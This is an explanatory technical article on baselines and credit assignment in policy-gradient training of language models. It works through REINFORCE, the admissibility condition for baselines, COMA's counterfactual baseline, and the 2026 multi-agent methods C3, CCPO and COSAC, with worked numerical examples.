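# Counterfactual, group and Monte Carlo baselines in language model policy gradients

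## Policy gradients on text and the rule a baseline must obey

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms. A system acts partly at random and receives a reward for the outcome. The algorithm then makes choices that led to good outcomes more likely and those that led to bad outcomes less likely. AI developers use these methods to train large language models. The model generates a response to a prompt, a grader scores the response, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The grader may be a program that checks a final answer, a suite of software tests, or a second network trained on human preferences.

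The updates are noisy because each one uses a limited number of sampled responses, and any response can succeed or fail by luck. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference number, called the baseline, from the reward before each update. A success then gets much more weight on a problem the model almost never solves than on one it solves nine times in ten.

Baselines differ in where the reference number comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average of the other responses only. Some methods sample extra completions from a partial response, and others train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients (COMA), a method for teams of cooperating agents, averages over the actions one agent could have taken while the other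 agents' actions stay fixed. Because these methods compare different things with different alternatives, they give credit for different things. They all depend on the same short derivation, which also determines what a baseline may contain.

### Text generation as a sequence of choices

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text.

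Reinforcement learning theory describes such a process as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Han and Hu (2026) define these for text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends that token to the prefix. Generation stops when the model draws an end-of-sequence token, and only the reward at that point can be nonzero. A cap on response length guarantees that generation eventually stops. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token given the prefix.

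Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $h_t$ for the prefix in which the model chooses that token, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The return $R$ is the sum of all rewards for the response, including any that arrive before the end. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same for every token.

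Tokens are often too small a unit for assigning credit. A step is a run of tokens, such as one line of a derivation, that receives a single credit. Everything below holds for steps as well as tokens, and a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### From expected reward to REINFORCE

Training aims to maximise the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average of $R$ over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. Gradient ascent needs the derivative of this average with respect to the parameters. For a fixed prompt,

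$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to enumerate. Sampling does not help yet either, because the terms carry no probabilities as weights and the sum is therefore not an average over what the model generates. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of the field, treat this as the first obstacle that any such method has to clear. An identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, clears it. Substituting it puts the missing probability back, and the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

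$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

A token's score is the gradient of its log-probability. This vector has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes the token more likely after that prefix. To apply the formula, we sample a response, multiply each token's score by the return, add up the results, and move the parameters a little in the resulting direction. A token's credit is the number that multiplies its score, and here every token gets the same credit, $R$.

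In a general decision process, the logarithm also contains terms for the environment's transitions. Shen and colleagues show that these terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The same applies when a model calls a search engine or runs code partway through a response. The tool's output becomes part of the prefix, but no gradient flows through it.

This method is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams (1992) introduced for small networks of random units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name abbreviates the update rule: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility." The characteristic eligibility is the score, and the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, so the algorithm included a baseline from the start. Williams first treated tasks in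 which the reward immediately follows each output, then extended the result to episodes of several time steps with one reward at the end, as when a language model's answer is graded. He proved that when the nonnegative factor is constant, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. He also reported that the episodic version was especially slow, which he found unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past time steps.

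### Value, action value and advantage

Uniform credit is correct on average but crude in any single case. Three definitions let us describe a better way to assign credit.

The value of a prefix, $V(h)$, is the expected return when the current policy continues from there. The action value, $Q(h, y)$, is the expected return after the model has taken a given token or step $y$ at that prefix and the current policy continues. The advantage is the difference:

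$$\mathrm{Adv}(h, y) = Q(h, y) - V(h).$$

A positive advantage means that the choice was better than the policy's average choice at the same prefix. All three quantities depend on the current policy, so a prefix from which a perfect mathematician would always succeed has a low value if the model usually gets the rest wrong.

Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps. It first picks approach A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then carries it out. It succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value is therefore 0.8 after A, 0.2 after B, and 0.5 at the prompt, which is the average of the two.

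Suppose the model samples a response that takes A and then fails. The return is 0, so plain REINFORCE gives both steps a credit of 0 and learns nothing from the response. But choosing A raised the expected return from 0.5 to 0.8, so the first step has an advantage of +0.3. The model then executed A badly, which lowered the expected return from 0.8 to 0, so the second step has an advantage of −0.8.

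The two advantages add up to −0.5, which is the return minus the value of the prompt. This equality holds in general because transitions are deterministic and no reward arrives before the end. The action value of a step therefore equals the value of the prefix it leads to, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. The advantages thus divide the difference between the return and the prompt's value among the steps of the response.

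### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average update alone

A baseline $b$ changes the credit of a token from $R$ to $R - b$. To see when this is harmless, look at what it subtracts from the expected gradient, namely the average of $b$ times the score. The key fact is that scores average to zero at every prefix:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

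where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever makes one token more likely makes others less likely, and across the policy's own draws these pushes cancel.

Now let $b$ depend on the prefix and possibly on other information, but let it be independent of the current token given the prefix. The average of the product then splits into a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \mid h_t ] = \mathbb{E}[\, b \mid h_t ] \cdot 0 = 0.$$

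The baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient, whatever number it is, so the update is still correct on average when the baseline is a poor estimate of the value. The argument also does not depend on where the reward comes from. *KL for a KL* (2026) applies it to distillation, where a student model receives a reward at every token based on the probability a teacher model assigns to that token.

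We can confirm the cancellation with the running example. Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of A against B, controls the first choice. At even odds, the score of A is +0.5 and the score of B is −0.5. The table shows what each of the four possible kinds of response contributes to the parameter's update, first with the return alone and then with a baseline of 0.5 subtracted from it.

| Response | Probability | Return × score | (Return − 0.5) × score |
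|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| A, fails | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B, succeeds | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| B, fails | 0.4 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Both columns average +0.15, the true gradient, so training shifts probability towards A at the same expected rate with or without the baseline. Without it, only successes move the parameter, and a lucky success with B pushes towards B. Subtracting the baseline lets failures move the parameter too, so a failed B pushes towards A.

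Williams described a starker case, in which a single random unit has two possible outputs that both earn positive rewards, one larger than the other. Without a baseline, every output the unit produces becomes more likely, including the worse one. The unit follows a biased random walk and may settle permanently on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favours the better output. As Williams acknowledged, his theorem gives no reason to prefer one admissible baseline to another. The baseline that minimises variance is not simply the average reward.

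The same cancellation justifies a common simplification for tasks with intermediate rewards. Rewards that arrived before position $t$ are already fixed when the model chooses $y_t$, so, like a baseline, they contribute zero to the expected gradient. Shen and colleagues use this argument to drop them, which leaves only the rewards that $y_t$ could still influence.

The proof assumes that the tokens are sampled from the policy being trained, which is often not true in practice. Han and Hu point out that large systems usually generate text with one software engine and compute gradients with another, and that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical parameters. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. With exact ratios, the weighted scores still average to zero. But many implementations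 clip extreme ratios for stability, and the weighted scores then generally no longer average to zero, so even a constant baseline can change the expected update.

### What the condition rules out

A baseline is admissible if it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It is enough for the baseline to be independent of the current token, given the prefix. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper on critics for language models, states this condition and lists what it excludes: later tokens of the same response, the reward the response received, and any feedback from a grader or environment that comes after the current token. All of these can depend on the current token.

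The clearest violation of the rule is to use a response's own return $R$ as its baseline. Every response then gets a credit of $R - R = 0$, so learning stops.

A subtler mistake is to use the value *after* a step as the baseline for that step. For the first step in the running example, this baseline would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The return also averages 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so the average credit of either approach is zero. The gradient of +0.15 disappears, and the model never learns to prefer A, even though these baselines predict the return better than 0.5 does. Predicting the return more accurately therefore doesn't make a baseline better if the accuracy comes from information about the choice being evaluated.

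A baseline can still use plenty of information. It can depend on earlier tokens of the same response, since they are part of the prefix, and so it may change from one position to the next. It can also use a reference answer that the model isn't given, because the answer existed before the response and carries no information about which token the model will draw. In one experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, the policy fills in a Sudoku while the critic is given the completed grid. The baseline can also use other responses to the same prompt, and their rewards, provided that the model generated those responses independently.

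The current choice is the unit of text that receives a single credit. If that unit is a step of forty tokens, the baseline must be independent of all forty given the prefix before the step. If it is a whole response, the baseline must be independent of the whole response given the prompt, which is how Han and Hu state the rule. Williams imposed a similar restriction on his episodic algorithm, whose single baseline had to be independent of every output in the episode. The token-level condition is less restrictive because it allows a separate baseline at each position, which can depend on all the text before that position.

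Venkatraman and colleagues note that independence is sufficient but not necessary. The product of baseline and score only has to average to zero, which can happen even when the baseline depends on the current choice. In the example, however, any such dependence biases the gradient, because a baseline that equals one number for A and another for B subtracts a quarter of their difference from it. In more complex settings, the bias can be benign. The group mean in GRPO includes the response's own reward and so breaks the independence condition, but before any further normalisation this only shrinks the update by a constant factor.

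### Subtracting, replacing and rescaling

Descriptions of training algorithms often use "advantage" for whatever number multiplies the score. The term can therefore refer to the result of three separate operations, which have different effects on what the model learns. The first two account for all the credits in the following table, which uses the earlier example of the response that takes A and then fails.

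| Credit | First step (takes A) | Second step (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0 |
| Return minus value of the prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Return minus value of the prefix | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Action value minus value of the prefix | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Subtracting a baseline turns the first row into the second or third. This changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. The second and third rows differ because the value has risen to 0.8 by the time the second step begins. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) treats these two rows as the same. It argues that with a single reward at the end "Every token receives the same advantage", but it gets this result by replacing the value of the prefix, used one line earlier, with the value of the prompt. A single final reward makes the *return* identical at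 every token, not the advantage. Credit is uniform in GRPO because the algorithm subtracts one number for the whole response, and a baseline that depends on the prefix would make credit vary even with the reward still at the end.

Both kinds of baseline give the first step of this response an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, because a later failure counts against the choice of A. The error averages out over many samples. A response that takes A gets an estimate of +0.5 four times in five and −0.5 once in five, and the average is the true advantage of +0.3.

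The second operation corrects this by replacing the observed return with an estimate of the action value. The replacement is legitimate because, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, the return is a one-sample estimate of the action value. The return of 0 came from one sampled continuation after the model chose A, and 0.8 is the average over all possible continuations. With exact action values, the expected gradient is again unchanged, and the credit for the first step no longer depends on which later steps were sampled. The credit for the second step stays at −0.8 because nothing follows it, so its action value equals its return.

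A critic's estimate must be accurate if it replaces the return, but not if it only serves as a baseline. Suppose a critic wrongly puts the value after A at 0.1 and correctly puts the value after B at 0.2. The wrong estimate does not change the expected gradient when it is the baseline for the second step, but it makes A look worse than B when it replaces the return of the first step. The expected gradient on the first choice then becomes −0.025 instead of +0.15, and training moves towards B, which fails four times in five.

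*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) makes the same distinction for a family of estimators with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's prediction one step ahead replaces the rest of the observed return, and the gradient is in general unbiased only if the critic is exact. At $\lambda = 1$, the full observed return is used and the critic is only a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. Values in between mix the two.

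Rescaling multiplies the finished credit by a positive number. Halving every credit in the table halves the length of the update without changing its direction, so a constant factor is equivalent to a change in the learning rate. Williams allowed his nonnegative factor to depend on the parameters and on time, but not on the input, and his proof uses that restriction. A factor that varies by prompt gives some prompts more weight than others, so the average update follows a weighted objective instead of the plain expected return. The original GRPO does this when it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Venkatraman and colleagues write such multipliers separately from the advantage in the update formula.

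## Counterfactual baselines, from COMA to language models

A counterfactual baseline is the expected return if the policy redrew one choice while certain other things, which must be specified, stayed fixed. For example, the value of a prefix is the expected return when the text so far is fixed and the policy redraws the current token and everything after it. The idea comes from research on how much each agent in a team contributed to a shared reward. Generating text is similar in that many separate choices produce one result, but the agents in the original work act simultaneously, while each token depends on the ones before it. A baseline that is admissible for a team of agents can therefore bias the gradient for a language model.

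### Difference rewards

When every member of a team learns from the same reward, an agent that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the agent that secured the win. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy in 2001, the difference reward. Each agent learns from the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action instead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the paper that introduced COMA, write it as

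$$D^i = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-i}, c^i)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $\mathbf{u}$ is the team's joint action, $\mathbf{u}^{-i}$ contains the actions of every agent except $i$, and $c^i$ is the default action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the second term as the team's reward without the agent, which corresponds to a default action of doing nothing.

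The second term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so an action that raises $D^i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. For the same reason, the term is an admissible baseline for any default, though the default does affect the noise. In the running example, treat the first choice as an agent's action and the success probabilities, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, as the rewards. If the default is B, choosing A gets a credit of +0.6 and choosing B gets 0. If the default is A, the credits are 0 and −0.6. Both defaults give the correct average gradient of +0.15, but samples of the default action have no effect on the parameter. Averaging the second term over the agent's own policy instead gives credits of +0.3 and −0.3, and every sample then contributes exactly +0.15. Wolpert and Tumer called this version the aristocrat utility.

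Difference rewards take a lot of computation because each agent needs an extra simulation, in which it takes a default action and the others act as before. A learned reward model can replace the simulator, but it still requires a default action, and Foerster and colleagues consider choosing one difficult in many applications. The aristocrat utility needs no default action, but it caused problems for algorithms that derive the policy from learned action values, because the utility and the policy depend on each other and a change in either changes the other. Earlier work therefore mostly used default actions.

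### How COMA computes its baseline

COMA uses the aristocrat utility in a policy gradient. Its agents see only part of the environment when they act, but the algorithm has access to the full state during training. One central critic can therefore learn $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, the expected return after the team takes joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. The credit of agent $i$ is

$$A^i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{v} \pi^i(v \mid h^i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-i}, v)\big),$$

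where $h^i$ is the agent's own history of observations and actions, and $v$ runs over the actions it could have taken. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It is the critic's expected return if agent $i$ redraws its action while all the others do exactly what they did.

Keeping the other actions fixed removes the noise that teammates' random choices add to an agent's credit. Suppose agent $i$ picks A or B at even odds, where A adds 0.8 to the team's score and B adds 0.2. A teammate independently adds 0 or 10, also at even odds, so the value of the state is 5.5. If agent $i$ picks B and the teammate adds 10, the team scores 10.2. Subtracting the value of the state would give agent $i$ a credit of +4.7 for the worse choice. COMA's baseline keeps the teammate's 10 and averages only over agent $i$'s actions, which gives 10.5, so the credit is −0.3.

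The baseline is admissible because each agent samples its action from its own history alone. Given those histories, the other agents' actions are independent of agent $i$'s action, so the scores of agent $i$ still average to zero. This also resolves the circularity of the aristocrat utility, because the baseline's expected contribution to the gradient is zero even though the baseline depends on the policy.

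In the first term, COMA replaces the observed return with the critic's estimate of the action value, so errors in that estimate can bias the gradient. The convergence proof by Foerster and colleagues therefore assumes that the critic has a suitable form and learns sufficiently faster than the policy.

The critic's design lets COMA compute the baseline efficiently. A network with one output for every joint action would need $|U|^n$ outputs for $n$ agents with $|U|$ actions each, or 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each. COMA instead feeds the other agents' actions into the network as inputs, so the network needs only one output for each action of agent $i$, or ten in this example. A single forward pass then gives the value of every action agent $i$ could take, with the other agents' actions fixed. The baseline is the average of these values weighted by the agent's policy, and COMA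 subtracts it from the value of the action the agent took. Because the agents share the critic, COMA can process them all in one batch.

### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The opposing team had the same units and followed the game's hand-written heuristics. Each agent saw only as far as its unit could shoot, so the agents had to learn from partial views where to stand and which enemy to attack together. They all received the same reward: the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, 10 points for each kill, and 200 points plus the team's remaining health for a win. Foerster and colleagues could not run extra simulations to compute difference rewards, because StarCraft cannot return to an arbitrary state and replay it with one action changed.

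The comparison included four variants that each lacked part of COMA. Two gave the agents critics that saw only local observations. The other two had a central critic. One estimated only the state value, and the other learned both the action value and the state value and used their difference as the credit. Each method had 35 independent training runs. The table gives the average percentage of games won at the end of training, along with the result of a simple hand-written strategy under the same restricted view.

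| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local critic, state value | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Local critic, action value | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central critic, state value | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central critic, action value minus state value | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written strategy | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

The variant in the fourth row is the closest test of the baseline, because it also uses central action values. COMA beat it by 4 to 10 percentage points, and Foerster and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual baseline is crucial. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every scenario except the one with wraiths. The variant also differs from COMA in a second way. It learns the value of the state separately, so errors in its two estimates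 need not cancel. With three marines, most of the improvement over local critics came from the central critic. In the mixed battle of dragoons and zealots, the hand-written strategy beat COMA's average by 16 points, and even the best COMA agents won only 65% of games.

### From simultaneous agents to successive tokens

With only one agent, there are no other actions to hold fixed. COMA's baseline becomes

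$$\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\, Q(s, v) = V(s),$$

which is the value of the state, and the credit is the ordinary advantage. In the running example, the credits are again +0.3 for choosing A and −0.8 for the failure that follows. For a single language model that writes one response, COMA therefore defines no new kind of credit. It offers only a particular way to compute the value, by averaging a critic's estimates over all possible next tokens.

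One could instead treat every position in the response as a separate agent, so that a response of 500 tokens is a team of 500 agents sharing one reward. Changing one token in COMA's formula would still not mean keeping the later tokens fixed, because COMA fixes only the actions that other agents take at the same moment, without seeing what agent $i$ does. The model writes the later tokens in response to the current one, so they are among the future actions that the action value already averages over.

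A two-token example shows the damage. The first token is x with probability 0.8 and y otherwise, and the second always copies the first. A matching pair gets a reward of 1, and any other pair gets 0. The model writes only matching pairs, so the expected return is 1 whatever the first token's probabilities are, and the true gradient for the first token is zero.

Suppose we compute the baseline by redrawing the first token and keeping the second. If the model wrote xx, the alternatives are xx, which earns 1, and yx, which earns 0, so the average reward under the policy is 0.8. If the model wrote yy, the alternatives are xy, which earns 0, and yy, which earns 1, so the average is 0.2. In both cases the baseline equals the probability of the token the model drew. With a sigmoid parameter, which sets the log-odds of x against y, the score of x is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the score of y is −0.8.

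| Response | Probability | Baseline | Credit | Score | Probability × credit × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.032 |
| yy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.128 |
| Sum | | | | | −0.096 |

The expected update is −0.096 instead of 0. If x has probability $p$, the same calculation gives $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is negative when x is the more likely token and positive when it is less likely. Training would push the policy towards an even split, although no response is better than any other. The second token reveals the first, so the baseline depends on the current choice, which biases the gradient here. Critic error isn't the cause, since every reward in the calculation is exact.

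Regenerating the second token removes the error. If the first token is redrawn as y, the model writes y again and receives a reward of 1. Both alternatives then have an action value of 1, so the baseline is 1 and both credits are 0.

The baseline with the old suffix also relies on rewards for texts that the model would never write, such as yx. The same happens in a real derivation if we change "n = 4" to "n = 5" in the second line and leave ten later lines that use 4. The altered text contradicts itself and may well fail the grader, so the original line looks indispensable even if the model would have reached the answer just as reliably after writing "n = 5". Keeping the suffix is harmless if the later tokens are independent of the current one given the prefix, but a language model conditions every new token on all the text before it.

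Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, work out what the aristocrat utility should become when agents act in sequence. They allow the baseline to depend only on the actions that came before. Among such baselines, they look for the one that makes the expected squared credit smallest after averaging over later actions. The answer is the expected reward given the earlier actions, since a mean minimises squared distance. This is the value of the prefix again. The resulting credit for the $k$-th action is

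$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}],$$

the change in expected reward when the $k$-th action becomes known. Both expectations let the later agents respond to whatever agent $k$ does.

### Replacing one message in a team of language models

Developers also combine several language models into teams. One model may write a plan, a second may carry it out, and a third may check the result, with a single reward for the final answer. Each message is a step, as defined earlier. The models take turns and read each other's messages, so the lesson of the two-token example applies.

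COSAC is one of three methods from 2026 that assign counterfactual credit in such teams. The other two are C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), from *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The methods differ in what they replace and in how they determine what the replacement would have earned.

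| Method | What it replaces | What stays fixed | Source of the counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | One agent's action | The state and the other agents' simultaneous actions | A critic predicts it |
| C3 | One message and all later messages | The record up to that message | The later agents run to the end and the real grader scores the result |
| CCPO | The first agent's message, by leaving it out, and the answer that followed | The problem | The second agent answers alone and the real grader scores the result |
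| COSAC | One agent's output and all later outputs | The earlier outputs | The agents write a continuation and a fitted model predicts its reward |

C3 first runs the team normally and records everything in a trace. At a chosen message, it samples $n$ alternatives from the same agent with the same input. It then restores the recorded prefix, inserts one alternative, and lets the later agents finish the task. It may do this several times for each alternative and average the rewards. Methods for single models value a step of a response in the same way. If $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average reward of alternative $j$ and all alternatives have the same number of continuations, the credit is

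$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

The baseline for each alternative is the average value of the others, so a message does not affect its own baseline. Suppose that in the running example one agent chooses between A and B and another carries out the choice. C3 samples two alternatives, with enough continuations to measure A's value of 0.8 and B's value of 0.2 precisely. If the first alternative is A, the second is equally likely to be A or B, so the first gets a credit of 0 or +0.6. The average credit is +0.3, which is A's true advantage.

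This works only if restoring the trace restores everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. The estimate is unbiased if the trace contains every relevant input, including the results of tool calls, the contents of memory and the decisions about which agent acts next. It is also unbiased if the trace omits a random component but the system redraws it from the correct distribution, though the credit becomes noisier. The guarantee fails if the outcome depends on something hidden that restoring the text cannot reset, such as an external system altered by an earlier action. The teams in their experiments satisfy the condition because each agent's input consists only of the problem, fixed templates and earlier messages.

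Chen and colleagues call such credit exact, by which they mean that it is correct on average and that no fitted model is involved. Any single estimate still contains sampling noise. With $c$ continuations per alternative, its variance, given the sampled messages, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message. With four alternatives and four continuations each, this is a third of $\sigma^2$. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. In six teams with between 2 and 10 messages per run, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted noise.

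Even when noise is low, credits are uninformative if the alternatives barely differ in value. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a two-agent team, 0.16 in a chain of three agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise grew somewhat between the shortest and the longest chain, but the variance of the true differences between the alternatives changed more, falling from 0.077 to 0.003. The first agent in the chain of ten only restates the problem, and one restatement leads to success about as often as another. C3 gives an unbiased estimate of such a message's value, but with four continuations its ranking of the alternatives is close to random.

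### Removing an agent instead of redrawing its message

CCPO is simpler. Li and colleagues study a pair of models, a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the final answer. To credit the Thinker, they run the Solver a second time without the Thinker's message. The credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}},$$

the reward of the pair minus the reward of the Solver alone. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the second run as starting from an empty prompt, but in the setup of Li and colleagues the Solver still receives the problem. Both runs are real, and the real grader scores both answers. The method has no matching counterfactual for the Solver, because removing it would leave no answer to grade. The Solver instead learns from a signal that combines the results of the two runs.

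The solo reward is an admissible baseline for the Thinker because the solo run never sees the Thinker's message, and Li and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But it compares the message with silence and not with the Thinker's average message. Suppose the Thinker in the running example chooses between A and B, and the Solver would succeed with probability 0.9 on its own. The average credit is then −0.1 for A and −0.7 for B. Both are negative, because either message makes the Solver worse. The average gradient is nevertheless

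$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.7) = +0.15,$$

the same as before. Training still moves towards A, the less harmful message.

By Li and colleagues' theorem, the raw margin and the shared reward produce the same expected update for the Thinker. They argue that the margin discourages free-riding, since a Thinker that makes no difference gets zero credit even when the pair succeeds. But any systematic difference in what the Thinker learns has to come from lower noise, or from the reshaping and normalisation that the implementation later applies to the margin, which the theorem does not cover. Li and colleagues show that the margin lowers noise if the solo reward is closer to the optimal baseline than zero is, in a weighted sense, but they do not claim that this always holds.

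Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of credit as biased. Removing an agent shifts the credit of every message at that point away from the true advantage by the same amount, and more samples do not reduce the shift. This is consistent with the theorem, because the shift does not change the expected gradient. It also leaves the ranking of the messages unchanged. The shift matters when comparing credits between agents, for example to decide which one contributed more.

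Chen and colleagues measured the shift on 150 mathematics problems by removing the first agent's message in a three-agent team and comparing the reward with the average over four sampled messages. They looked separately at 52 problems on which the message strongly affected later answers and the four alternatives earned different rewards. The mean shift on these problems was only +0.02, but the middle half of the shifts ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. Part of this spread is sampling noise, because the average for the normal team came from 16 runs per problem. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

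The training results for CCPO are mixed. Li and colleagues trained four base models with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems, once with the shared reward and once with counterfactual credit. On MATH500, a test set of 500 similar problems, counterfactual credit improved every model's accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 57.5% to 45.0%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.5% to 52.5%. With a different optimiser, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more grader calls than the shared-reward runs. Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

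They also removed the Thinker at test time from three of the trained pairs. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0%, and from 77.6% to 76.0%. The Solvers do use the Thinker's message, but in two of the three pairs the Thinker adds less than two points, which leaves little for better credit assignment to improve.

### Predicting the reward of a continuation

C3 and CCPO obtain a real reward each time they try an alternative. A trained model could predict the reward instead, as COMA's critic does. Chen and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost this way. They collected 500 decision points from a two-agent team, with four alternative messages at each point and four continuations per message. They trained a critic on 400 of these points to predict a message's average reward. On the remaining points, they compared both methods with a reference ranking based on 16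 fresh continuations per message. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.69 for C3, using its four continuations, and 0.29 for the critic. Two independent references of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation one could expect.

The critic was a text encoder far smaller than the model whose messages it scored, and it was trained on few examples. Four times as much data did not close the gap. This critic ranked messages for the same problem poorly, but the experiment does not show how a larger one would do. The main reason to use a critic is that it can score a message without new continuations.

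COSAC predicts less than a critic does. The agents themselves write the continuation, so the method doesn't have to guess how they would respond to a different message. Only the reward comes from a fitted model. The simplest version assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions,

$$\hat{f}(a_1, \dots, a_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{\varphi}_k(a_k),$$

and estimates them by a regularised linear regression on the current batch of runs. To credit agent $k$, COSAC keeps the earlier outputs and draws two sets of continuations. One set keeps the agent's actual output and redraws only the later ones, and the other redraws the agent's output as well. The credit is the difference between the average predicted rewards of the two sets. With the additive model, the contributions of earlier agents cancel. What remains is the agent's direct contribution plus the change it caused in what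 later agents did. The second part would be missing if the later outputs stayed fixed.

Linear regression needs a limited number of categories, but a message can be any text. On multiple-choice questions, Deshmukh and colleagues sorted outputs by the answer they selected. On programming tasks, they used an existing text encoder to turn each output into a vector and grouped similar vectors into bins. All messages in a bin have the same representation in the reward model, so COSAC cannot assign credit for differences between them.

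Because predicted rewards replace the observed return, an error in the reward model can bias the gradient. Deshmukh and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-agent game in which the reward depends only on whether the agents' choices have the same parity. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent this rule. With the additive model, COSAC learned more slowly than a method that gave both agents the shared reward. Its average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared-reward method. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

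In artificial problems with known rewards, the researchers compared the estimated credits with the true ones. With 16 agents and an additive reward, COSAC's mean squared error was about 30 times lower than that of the shared reward and about half that of C3. As interactions between agents grew stronger, COSAC's error rose, but it remained the most accurate method.

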